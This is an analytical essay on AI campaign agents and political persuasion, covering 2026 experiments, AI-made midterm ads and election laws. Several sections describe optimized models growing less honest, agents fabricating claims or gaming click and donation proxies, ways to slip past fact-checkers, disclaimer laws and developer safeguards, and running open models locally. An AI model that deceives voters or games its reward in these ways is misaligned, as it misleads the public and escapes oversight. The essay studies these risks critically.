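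These results may not hold for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads, but that instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less. Studies also disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. The British experiments found it 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message, whereas *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring clearly beat a generic message. An agent that tested its own messages would only need to find out what works for its own model and voters.

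### Did the false claims do the persuading?

The instructions that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the British researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. An AI model did most of the fact-checking, but its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

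One explanation is that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. Another is that a chatbot trying to make many claims gets careless or runs short of true ones. David Rand, who worked on the British experiments and the election experiments, favors the second. He told Science News that lies aren't more compelling than the truth, but that a chatbot that has to produce a huge number of facts will use up the good ones and turn to worse ones.

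To test whether inaccurate claims make a model more persuasive, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information. It made slightly more inaccurate claims and was 0.7 points less persuasive, though that difference could be due to chance. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims helped once they accounted for the total number of claims.

The fabrication test is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. At 10 claims per conversation, that is one extra false claim every four conversations. Even if a false claim added 0.6 points of persuasion and a true one 0.3, the instruction would have added less than 0.1 points, far too little for the experiment to detect. A better test would fix the number of claims and vary how many were false, say 0, 5 or 10 out of 20.

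The later comparison with human experts also links persuasiveness to the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims participants heard was nearly unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied.

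However, persuasion doesn't always come at the expense of accuracy. In a Canadian election experiment, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. A chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, raised his vote by 7.2 points when it could use facts and 2.5 points when it couldn't. With facts, its statements were also about 7 points more accurate on a 100-point scale.

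The evidence suggests that the false claims were mostly a byproduct of making more claims. This is only partly reassuring, because if voters respond equally to true and false claims, an agent will use whichever is easier to produce.

Leaving out the false claims might make the AI only slightly less persuasive. The researchers estimated that their most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which about 15.5 would be accurate and 6.6 inaccurate, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 in an average conversation. If each claim really adds 0.3 points, dropping the false ones would reduce the effect by about 2 points, and replacing them with true ones would not reduce it at all.

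### When the conclusion itself is false

An agent can make many true arguments for or against most government policies, but it has fewer to choose from when it is trying to convince voters of something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models discussed a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models argued either for or against the theory, and their instructions allowed them to lie.

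On average, arguing for the truth gave the models no consistent advantage. They could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for a theory rated the AI as more informative than did people who heard the case against one. But the models arguing for the theories became far less persuasive when Costello and colleagues told them to use only accurate information. Corrections afterward also reversed the increase in belief.

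An agent trying to show that Moss would be a better senator than Hale can probably make a strong case with true claims. One trying to convince voters that Hale takes bribes, when Hale doesn't, needs falsehoods or misleading hints. An honesty rule would barely restrict the first agent but would rule out almost everything the second could use. A vote-maximizing agent isn't committed to either message, so its choice depends on whether the bribery story would win more votes than the best honest argument. Costello and colleagues' results show that an AI can make people believe such a story, but they don't show that the story would change how people vote.

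### Getting voters to listen

People in these experiments were paid to take part, and most voters wouldn't choose to spend 10 minutes discussing politics with a campaign's chatbot. An agent could try to get around this by persuading people while they use a chatbot for something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved them by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

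A 1-point shift could still decide a close election if it applied to votes, but few campaigns control a chatbot that voters use every day. A campaign would usually have to invite people to talk to its chatbot. Suppose Moss's agent invites 50,000 voters to a text conversation, 1 percent accept, and the conversations raise Moss's margin among those 500 people by 5 percentage points. That adds 25 votes to Moss's margin. An ordinary ad that raised the margin by 0.1 points among all 50,000 would add 50.

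The effects of conversation also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is still unusually durable for political persuasion, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Because the effect fades, an agent would have reason to hold most of its conversations shortly before the vote.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside experiments, although every campaign has access to the technology. Much of this may be because it is hard to get voters to listen. That difficulty could also push an agent back toward short ads and texts, which have no room for 37 facts, so being able to produce them quickly would no longer help.

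Opponents could also make conversations with a campaign's chatbot less effective by warning voters that it is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. When a short message warned people that the AI was biased against their party, ChatGPT persuaded them 28 percent less. In a race where Moss used a chatbot, Hale's agent might gain more by attacking the chatbot than by attacking Moss.

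### What this implies for attacks

The election chatbots persuaded people without much need for attacks, but their instructions discouraged attacking. Lin and colleagues told them to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based" and to focus on their own candidate's strengths. Vargiu and Nai draw the hopeful lesson that civility and facts still matter. There is good evidence that facts matter, since some chatbots weren't allowed to use them and were less persuasive, at least in Canada. The evidence for civility is weaker because no chatbot was told to be rude.

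Lin and colleagues did record how much the chatbots used 27 strategies, including criticizing the opponent, name-calling and stirring up anger. These records can't settle the matter either, because a chatbot might criticize Trump more when talking to someone who already had doubts about him, which would make the criticism appear more effective than it was. Researchers would need to assign the strategies at random, with one chatbot praising its candidate, another criticizing the opponent and a third doing both, all using the same number of verified facts.

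Some indirect evidence suggests that AI is better at weakening political views than strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their views on issues such as housing and immigration, but failed to make them more confident. The effect lasted up to 21 days. If the same were true of feelings about candidates, an agent might gain more from raising doubts about Hale among Hale's supporters than from praising Moss to Moss's supporters. But loyalty to a candidate may not change in the same way as views on housing policy, and Lin and colleagues' chatbots did make supporters keener to vote.

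The findings on facts suggest that an agent that learned from these conversations would probably attack with a long list of specific claims about Hale's votes, budgets and broken promises, and spend less time on insults. This fits the earlier evidence that voters tolerate criticism of an opponent's record better than personal attacks. It also fits the American election experiment, in which chatbots were more persuasive when discussing policy than when discussing the candidates' personal qualities.

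Such attacks could be especially prone to error. A model has plenty of true material on health policy, but there may be only five or six damaging facts about a first-term state legislator. If the agent has learned that 20 claims work better than 6, it may exaggerate or invent the rest. When Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write opening replies for the US experiment, statements about personal qualities were about 4 points less accurate, on a 100-point scale, than statements about policy. In every model, statements supporting Trump were also much less accurate than statements supporting Harris.

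### Can an optimized model stay honest?

El and Zou conclude that their models became more dishonest despite instructions to stay truthful. This is correct but incomplete, because the instructions sometimes failed even before training. Qwen added numbers to 5.70 percent of its speeches before training and 6.97 percent afterward, so most of the problem existed before the optimization.

The British experiments tested something closer to a campaign agent's cycle on real people. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. On two open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. When the researchers instead trained the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most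 persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasion hardly changed.

A developer could also subtract a penalty from the reward for each false claim that a fact-checking model catches. Suppose every claim adds 0.3 points of persuasion, whether or not it is true, and the checker catches 80 percent of false ones. A false claim then scores worse than silence only if the penalty is more than 0.3/0.8, or 0.375 points. If the agent could make a true claim instead, any penalty is enough to make the true claim score higher. A mild penalty could therefore work well on subjects with plenty of true material but fail on the legislator with only five or six faults.

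The agent would still learn any bad behavior the checker missed. If a campaign penalized only the numbers that El and Zou's test looks for, the agent could make false claims without numbers. El and Zou suggest running such checks during training but warn that no single check catches every kind of bad behavior.

Some developers' safeguards are stronger than an instruction in a prompt. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election speeches. But a campaign could choose a model without these safeguards. In the British experiments, selecting the best of several replies made an open model with only 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A campaign could run a model of that size on its own computers and train it for any purpose.

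Rand, quoted by The Good Men Project, warns that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". An agent penalized for false claims but rewarded for persuasion would still have an incentive to run selective ads like Moss's about veterans' care.

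## What campaigns can measure, and the AI-made ads of the 2026 US midterms

An agent can improve only what its campaign can measure, and a campaign can rarely measure how many votes an ad wins. Ballots are secret, and a single ad changes so few votes that even a large experiment may miss the effect.

### How many people a test needs

In Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments during the 2016 campaign, watching an ad shifted vote intention by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The number of people a randomized experiment needs in each group to detect an effect of that size is

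*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

Here *p* is the share of people who support the candidate and *δ* is the difference the campaign hopes to detect. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. In an evenly split electorate, *n* is 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.007², or 80,000 people in each group.

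Halving the difference between two groups quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. If one ad adds 0.7 points and another adds 0.35, telling them apart takes 320,000 people in each of the two groups. At $2.50 per participant, the price Hewitt and colleagues assumed in their simulations, that comparison would cost $1.6 million.

A campaign would need fewer people if it asked everyone whom they support before showing the ad. If those answers explain 80 percent of the variation in later answers, 16,000 people per group are enough to detect a 0.7-point effect. An agent also doesn't need to be nearly certain before it acts. With 5,000 people per group and no earlier answers to draw on, an ad that is 0.7 points better than another will get the higher score about 76 percent of the time, so an agent that picks the higher-scoring ad will still do much better than one that guesses.

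But these tests measure survey answers. To learn from real votes, a campaign has to compare vote results across places, as Armando Lamberti's volunteers did with the precincts of Cava de' Tirreni. If precinct results have a standard deviation of 4 points after accounting for past elections, detecting a 0.7-point effect takes about 510 precincts in each group. The results also arrive too late to help that candidate.

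### What the proxies reward

A pretest is the proxy closest to votes, but it favors ads whose effects last only a few minutes, on people who have agreed to watch. Nobody skips the ad, and nobody hears the opponent's reply, whose absence helps misleading claims more than true ones. The results also depend on the questions. If a pretest asks only what people think of Hale, Moss's attacks will look good no matter how much backlash they cause against Moss. If it asks which ad people liked best, it will probably favor positive ads, since many people say they dislike attacks. Asking people about both candidates, whom they would vote for and how likely they are to vote avoids most of this bias.

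How much people like an ad is a tempting measure because it is cheap to collect and easy to explain to a client. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, reported that consumers were more likely to prefer human-made ads to AI-generated ones. An agent scored on preference might therefore learn to hide signs of AI without learning which ads win votes.

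Simulated voters cost so little that an agent could test every draft ad on them. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024) found that ChatGPT could match the average answers in a large American election survey, but that its answers varied less than real people's and changed with small differences in the prompt's wording. An ad that pleases one group and infuriates another could therefore look harmless when tested on simulated voters.

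It is unclear whether simulated voters favor attacks. In El and Zou's experiments, training on simulated votes made speeches more populist, but the size of the effect depended on how the researchers described the audience. There is more reason to expect simulated voters to favor falsehoods about local matters. A language model's training data may show that crime is falling nationally, but it probably doesn't cover how Hale's budget treated veterans' offices, which a real voter might learn from a neighbor who works at one. An agent that tests thousands of drafts on simulated voters may also find phrases that win simulated votes but don't appeal to real voters.

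Hostile posts tend to get more clicks and shares. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analyzed about 2.7 million posts by news organizations and members of Congress. Each additional word about the other side was associated with 67 percent higher odds that a post would be shared, and such words predicted sharing better than negative language in general did. This is a correlation, and politicians may write about their opponents mostly on days when everyone is paying attention to politics. The randomized Upworthy headlines are better evidence of cause and effect, and negative words raised their clicks only slightly. Both results still suggest that negative messages get more engagement, but most people who share an attack on Hale would never have voted for Hale.

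Donations come disproportionately from a campaign's most committed supporters, many of whom live outside the district and can't vote in it. But unlike clicks, donations are useful in themselves. If television advertising gains one vote for every $200 spent, as Hewitt and colleagues assumed, an attack that raises an extra $20,000 pays for 100 votes and is worth sending even if the campaign loses 60 votes to backlash. An agent rewarded only for donations would send the attack even if the campaign lost 500 votes. An agent maximizing votes should therefore convert donations into votes at a realistic price and subtract the votes lost.

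Choosing ads by clicks can make them much more hostile while gaining few votes, even if clicks are somewhat correlated with votes. For example, a campaign might have 50 drafts whose true effects on votes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Clicks might have a correlation of 0.2 with those effects and 0.6 with how hostile the drafts are. If everything follows a bell curve, the draft with the most clicks will on average be only about 0.2 points better than a typical draft at winning votes, but it will be 1.35 standard deviations more hostile, which puts it above about 91 percent of drafts.

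### Who chose the goals in 2026

Campaigns in 2026 used AI much more to produce messages than to choose them. Besides the ad variants, simulated audiences and text-message chatbots described earlier, they used it to personalize outreach to voters. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that in January, voters in one major Senate race started seeing official ads made wholly or mostly by AI.

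Republicans told Axios that AI-generated ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. One of their ads attacked Michigan's Democratic Senate candidates in the style of a video game. In Ohio, a Republican super PAC (an outside group that can raise and spend unlimited money) made an ad about Sherrod Brown, a former senator trying to return to Washington. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes the ad, in which a lifelike fake Brown lingers at the end of a birthday party, picks at the cake and pockets a noisemaker while his hosts wish he would leave.

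People decided to attack Brown and came up with the party, or at least approved it. They also decided what would count as success, though often without much thought. Advertisers on Meta, for example, have long had to choose an objective from a menu that includes awareness, traffic and engagement. The menu doesn't include votes, so a campaign worker has to choose a proxy, and the software then looks for people who will respond in that way. Likewise, a consultant who uses a testing platform to pick the best of 200 ads lets the platform's designers define "best".

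An automated campaign could go wrong in the same way without anyone intending it. A manager might tell an agent to win votes, but if a junior employee connects it to a dashboard that shows only clicks and donations, the agent would learn to get those instead.

### Counting the AI-made ads

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) began counting AI-made ads during the midterms and published its first total in May. By September 4, it had found nearly five times as many (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the project's October total. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that few of the ads carried an AI disclaimer. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher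 figure, which it credited to the journalism institute Poynter.

| Date of report | AI-made ads | Spending | Ads from the Republican side | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million | About 80% | More than 70% |
| November 12 | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Not given |

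AI-made ads clearly became more common, but the table may overstate how fast. In May, Wesleyan's staff had just begun coding the year's ads, so some of the later growth may come from a more thorough search. The November figure may also use a different counting method. Even $187 million is only about 1.6 percent of the $11.6 billion that campaigns spent on advertising.

All Wesleyan's totals are undercounts. Its researchers followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and looked for deepfakes and other visible signs of AI. They could easily miss an ad with an AI-written script or a computer-generated wheat field behind the candidate. They were also more likely to find ads with disclaimers, so the true share without one is probably higher than the table shows.

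Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the missing disclaimers on a patchwork of state legislation. Campaigns may also have thought that disclaimers would lose them votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes an experiment in which the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Voters trusted the labeled videos less and were less receptive to their message. FiftyPlusOne takes this as a sign that AI-made ads might backfire, but it is better evidence that labels backfire, because the researchers varied the label and most of the AI-made ads in 2026 didn't have one.

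Wesleyan's May and September reports sort the ads by party, spending and disclaimer, but not by tone, so they can't show whether AI-made ads were more negative than others. Many were attacks. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes *The New York Times* on how Republicans used AI to show their opponents beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Republicans also did this to each other. In Maine's race for governor, one ad showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

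Other AI-made ads were boasts. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads that show Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman, and Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California, as a gladiator in front of a cheering crowd. No sensible viewer would take either scene as real. Fans made many of Pratt's videos, so some of the most widely shared AI-made campaign videos of the year didn't come from a campaign.

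Even if Wesleyan had recorded tone, its list would be a poor guide to what share of AI-made ads are attacks. The list depends partly on news coverage, and reporters are more likely to cover a fake video of an opponent than a flattering AI-made picture of a candidate's hometown, so attacks will be overrepresented. A fairer comparison would take every ad from a random sample of campaigns, ask the campaigns how they made each one, and compare the tone of the AI-made ads with that of the rest.

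### The Texas Senate race

The most prominent target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's campaign arm for the Senate, published an AI-made video of Talarico reading his own social media posts. PolitiFact notes that the posts were real. The ad quoted them accurately and misled viewers only about whether Talarico had said the words aloud.

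Later ads went further. In June, Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with Donald Trump, announced that it would spend six figures on an ad in which a fake Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" in praise of gender transitions for minors. PolitiFact reports that on the same day, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas shared a picture that portrayed Talarico as a woman. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, also used an AI-made Talarico in an ad. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry such ads would lead voters to doubt real footage as well as believe fakes. That doubt would also weaken honest attacks, since a candidate caught on camera could say the video was fake.

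AI supplied the footage for these attacks, but not their subject. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* found that transgender issues came up in 14 percent of pro-Republican ad airings in House races. Before AI, a group attacking Talarico needed a damaging clip of him or an actor who looked like him. Candidates can film their own positive ads, but their opponents won't agree to appear in attack ads. AI may therefore have cut the cost of attack ads more than that of positive ads, which could give an agent on a fixed budget another reason to produce attack ads.

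*AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes the ads Talarico ran in response. In one, he walks through a warehouse full of televisions showing the attacks. He denies that he belongs to the Chinese Communist Party or supports sex change surgery for children, then adds that "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". In another, which carries a disclaimer that humans made it, he accuses Paxton of selling off Texas for data centers.

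These replies were also attacks. The fakes had given Talarico evidence that his opponents were dishonest, and he used it to criticize Paxton. An ordinary pretest would miss this drawback for his opponents. But Talarico had to repeat the accusations to deny them, and he used advertising time on a subject his opponents had chosen.

Talarico won even though Paxton's side had much more money. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that advertisers spent about $185 million on the race in the four weeks to October 25, and that only about 30 percent of it favored Talarico. Paxton himself spent almost nothing on ads between September 8 and September 27. Over that period, outside groups paid for 82.5 percent of the advertising in the race, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections*. Voters couldn't punish those groups at the polls, although they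 could still punish Paxton for what his allies did.

### What the results can't show

Paxton's loss to Talarico doesn't show whether the deepfakes worked. Without them, he might have lost by more, or he might have won. Republicans generally had a bad year in 2026, including those whose allies never used AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports that the main issues in federal campaign ads were the cost of living and taxes. By late October, advertisers were moving money from Georgia and North Carolina into more Republican states such as Kansas and Nebraska.

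The Republican side made most of the AI-made ads, so comparing candidates who had them with candidates who didn't would largely compare Republicans with Democrats. If the political climate lowered every Republican's result by 6 points and AI-made ads added 1 point for those who used them, those Republicans would still finish 5 points below expectations, and the ads would seem to have failed even though they helped.

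Comparing Republicans only with other Republicans wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the political climate lowered Republicans' results by 8 points in competitive states and 4 points elsewhere, and groups ran AI-made ads only in the competitive states. If the ads gained 1 point, Republicans would still lose 7 points there and 4 elsewhere, so the ads would appear to have hurt them by 3 points. Adjusting for how competitive each race was would help, but groups may also have chosen their targets for reasons researchers can't see, such as private polls showing a candidate in trouble.

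Even a good estimate of the Talarico ads' effect would not show how much the AI contributed. An ad with a fake Talarico singing about gender transitions contains an accusation, a joke and a deepfake, and any of them could win or lose votes. To separate their effects, researchers would need a version with the same accusation but no fake footage.

Campaigns could have run such a test in Texas, since many streaming and social media ads can be aimed at particular areas. A group could have shown the deepfake in 500 randomly chosen precincts, an ordinary attack making the same accusation in another 500 and neither ad in 500 more, then compared the votes. About that many precincts are needed to detect a 0.7-point effect under the earlier assumptions. Some voters would have seen the deepfake in the news anyway, so the measured effect would be smaller than the true one, but the comparison would still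 be far more informative than the result of one race.

### Why people's choices are weak evidence about agents

If careful testing on voters had selected the AI-made ads of 2026, both parties would probably have used them, since both had access to the same technology and were competing for many of the same voters. But in September, 80 percent of the ads came from the Republican side and 11 percent from the Democratic side. Differences in taste, caution and attitudes to AI seem a more likely explanation than AI-made ads working better for Republicans. Some operatives quoted by Axios thought that deepfakes would annoy voters or make the sponsor look dishonest, and Democrats campaigned against the ads as a sign of dishonesty.

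A vote-maximizing agent wouldn't share either party's tastes unless its training data or instructions included them. It might drop deepfakes after a few poor scores, or run them for Democrats too if they scored well. The number of deepfakes consultants bought is evidence of what they like, can afford and think works.

Records from inside an automated campaign would be much better evidence. They would have to include every draft the agent wrote, even the discarded ones, with each draft's score and the proxy used to calculate it. If attacks made up 20 percent of the first batch and 60 percent of the tenth, researchers could check whether the scores had caused the increase. They could then rerun the same agent with a different proxy, such as vote intention instead of clicks, to see whether it still turned to attacks.

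The midterms are more informative about human supervision. A campaign could limit its agent by having staff review every ad, but this works only if the staff would reject the worrying ones. Several Republican groups knowingly paid to show voters fake footage of Talarico and Brown doing things they never did. These groups would presumably have approved similar ads if an agent had proposed them with high test scores.

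## Laws and platform rules that change the payoff from attacks and falsehoods

An agent rewarded only for its candidate's vote share would ignore a fine that arrives after the election, because the fine can't change the vote and the agent isn't rewarded for saving money. A rule affects such an agent if breaking it loses the candidate votes or if the rule keeps a message from reaching voters. A rule that cancels a dishonest win matters only if the campaign has told the agent to treat a cancelled win as a loss.

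### When deception is worth the fine

Most campaigns care about money as well as votes. Let *G* be the number of votes by which a misleading ad beats the best honest one, *w* the value of a vote to the campaign in dollars, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance of having to pay it. The campaign comes out ahead by deceiving when

*wG* > *pF*

If nobody corrects it, Moss's misleading ad about veterans' care gains 3 more votes than the honest ad about the bridge, so *G* is 3. At the $200 per vote that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for television, those votes are worth $600, so a $5,000 fine would deter Moss only if the chance of paying it were above 12 percent. In a statewide race, the same ad might gain 300 extra votes, worth $60,000, so the fine wouldn't deter even a campaign that was certain to pay it.

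Real fines can be smaller than this. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) describes a new Louisiana law that requires a warning on certain deepfakes of candidates. Leaving the warning off can bring a fine of up to $2,000, the price of ten votes. It can also bring up to two years in prison, and a campaign manager who fears prison may forbid the agent to make deepfakes at all.

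Deepfake laws that require proof of intent are harder to enforce when nobody reads what the agent produces. Some states require proof that whoever distributed a deepfake intended to deceive, while others punish people who should have known that it was fake, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Where prosecutors must prove intent, a manager who approved 300 drafts in an afternoon could truthfully say that he hadn't noticed the fake one. He has more reason to check the drafts where the law punishes people who should have known.

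### Rules that cost votes

Since 2002, US law has required candidates for federal office to state in their television and radio ads that they approved the message. Congress hoped candidates would attack less if they had to put their own name and voice to their attacks. But in experiments published in 2018, Minah Jung and Clayton Critcher found that the statement made attacks on an opponent's policies more effective, apparently by making them seem more credible. If that holds for real ads, an agent that included the statement in the ads it pretested would learn to make more policy attacks.

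Newer laws require AI disclaimers. By June 2026, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes, and 28 of them required disclosure, according to the Kansas Press Association. The other three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) banned some deepfakes even if they were labeled, and MultiState counts Oregon as a fourth. California's label for ads by political committees reads "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

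In the consultants' experiment described earlier, labels made voters more skeptical of an ad's message, so a label probably reduces the votes an ad gains. A labeling rule might therefore lead an agent to make the same attack without a deepfake. Suppose a deepfake of Hale gains Moss 10 votes without a label and 6 with one, while an ordinary ad making the same accusation gains 8. An agent that had to label the deepfake would run the ordinary ad instead.

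FiftyPlusOne points out that these laws also often apply only to media meant to harm a candidate, so Spencer Pratt's AI-made videos of himself may not have needed a label in California. An agent in a state with such a law could avoid the label by spending its AI budget on false boasts about its own candidate.

Some state laws also leave a gap by applying only during a set period before the election. That period is usually 90 days, but MultiState reports that Texas uses 30. The AI-made ads about James Talarico appeared in March and June, months before the Texas period began. Because the effects of ads fade, these laws still cover the weeks when a deepfake would be most valuable, but they don't stop a campaign from using one earlier to shape voters' first impressions of an unfamiliar opponent.

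Brazil's right of reply takes advertising time from the attacker, which affects votes more directly. If a court finds that a party has used its free broadcast time to slander an opponent or spread a falsehood, the opponent can answer in the offender's time. The reply lasts as long as the offense, with a minimum of one minute. A party that airs a 15-second lie can therefore lose a full minute of its own advertising. Many of the people who heard the lie will also hear the answer, which raises *q* in the earlier formula for corrections.

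Even an agent that cared only about votes would have to consider this loss, but it would weigh it against the chance that the court rules too late. The thousands of lawsuits that Nakaguma and Souza studied show that Brazilian candidates still make accusations that their targets consider false.

### Rules that can cancel a win

British law bans publishing a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election, unless the publisher had reasonable grounds to believe it. Phil Woolas, a Labour member of Parliament, kept his seat by 103 votes in May 2010 after his campaign material suggested that his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, had courted Islamist extremists. Watkins challenged the result, and that November a special election court cancelled it and barred Woolas from the House of Commons for three years.

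Labour won the new election with a different candidate and a majority of more than 3,500. An agent rewarded for Labour's seats would therefore have lost the seat for only a few months, though one rewarded for Woolas's own career would have done badly. The offense is also narrow, and usually wouldn't cover a false claim about an opponent's policies or a false boast like Moss's about cutting crime in half.

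The threat of losing the seat deters leading candidates more than trailing ones. If *h* is the chance of winning honestly, *d* the chance of winning with the lie and *r* the chance that a court cancels a dishonest win, then a campaign that wants to hold the seat gains by lying when

*d*(1 − *r*) > *h*

Suppose a lie adds 2 percentage points to either candidate's chance of winning. For a leader whose chance would rise from 90 to 92 percent, a 3 percent risk of having the win cancelled is enough to make honesty the better choice. For a trailing candidate whose chance would rise from 10 to 12 percent, the risk would have to be about 17 percent. A rule that punishes only winners therefore deters trailing candidates less, although they already have the most to gain from attacking.

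Brazil has gone further than Britain. Under rules its electoral court adopted in 2024, a candidate who uses a deepfake can lose the right to run or, after winning, lose the office. Minnesota's deepfake law also lets a court take away a convicted candidate's nomination or office.

### Rules that remove the option

If a ban is backed only by a fine, a campaign agent can still run the ad when the expected votes are worth the fine. The ban removes that option only if a platform, broadcaster or other intermediary refuses to carry the ad or takes it down quickly.

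In Mexico, parties can't buy television or radio time. The national electoral institute distributes it and can order slanderous ads off the air. Until a 2014 reform, parties also couldn't denigrate other parties or public institutions. The ban could cover harsh but accurate criticism, so an AI agent campaigning under it would have had reason to avoid some true attacks as well as false ones.

South Korea bans deepfake campaign videos in the 90 days before an election, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. The ban also covers flattering deepfakes, so an agent couldn't get around it by making one of its own candidate, though it could still make a false ad without deepfakes.

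South Australia's law covers ordinary election ads. Since 1985, it has been an offense to authorize one containing a supposed statement of fact that is materially inaccurate and misleading. The electoral commissioner can ask the advertiser to withdraw the ad and publish a retraction, and a court can cancel an election if misleading ads affected the result. Because the statement has to be inaccurate as well as misleading, Moss could probably stay within the law by saying "Hale voted for a budget that closed a veterans' office", which is true and leaves much the same impression.

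Britain bans paid political ads on television and radio and gives the parties free broadcasts instead. This removes the most expensive way to repeat an attack, but campaigns can still use leaflets and online ads, and Woolas lost his seat over printed material.

American law does nearly the opposite. A broadcast station that runs a candidate's ads can't censor them, even if it knows they are false, but it may refuse ads from outside groups. An agent working for Moss's campaign could therefore be sure of getting the veterans' ad on local television, while one working for a group supporting Moss would need the station's lawyers to approve it.

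Companies that make AI models can block campaign material earlier, while the agent is still writing it. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibits political campaigning with its models. Anthropic loosened its policy the same year to permit ordinary campaign content, but kept its bans on deception and on targeting voters. These rules could stop a campaign that depends on a commercial model if the company detects the violation, but not one that runs an open model on its own computers.

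### When platforms stop selling political ads

The European Union's regulation on political advertising took full effect in October 2025. It requires political ads to carry a label showing who paid and which election the ad concerns, and online political ads go into a public database. The regulation doesn't require ads to be true. Advertisers can use personal data to target people online only with their explicit consent, and they can't build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's yearly worldwide turnover.

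These requirements could reduce the gains from attacks without banning any. The earlier examples depended on showing a harsh ad only to voters who would tolerate it, or only to those who preferred Moss to Pike. With less data, the agent would show such ads to more of the wrong voters, increasing backlash and spillover. The database would also let Hale's campaign find and answer an attack it was never meant to see.

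Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable. An agent there could no longer buy an audience on Facebook, Instagram or YouTube, or use ads to test messages cheaply on randomly chosen people. It could still write ordinary posts for the candidate's account, but it would depend on users to share them. Hostile posts about the other side tend to spread further than others, so the withdrawal might have made attacks more attractive to European campaigns, though nobody has yet shown whether it did.

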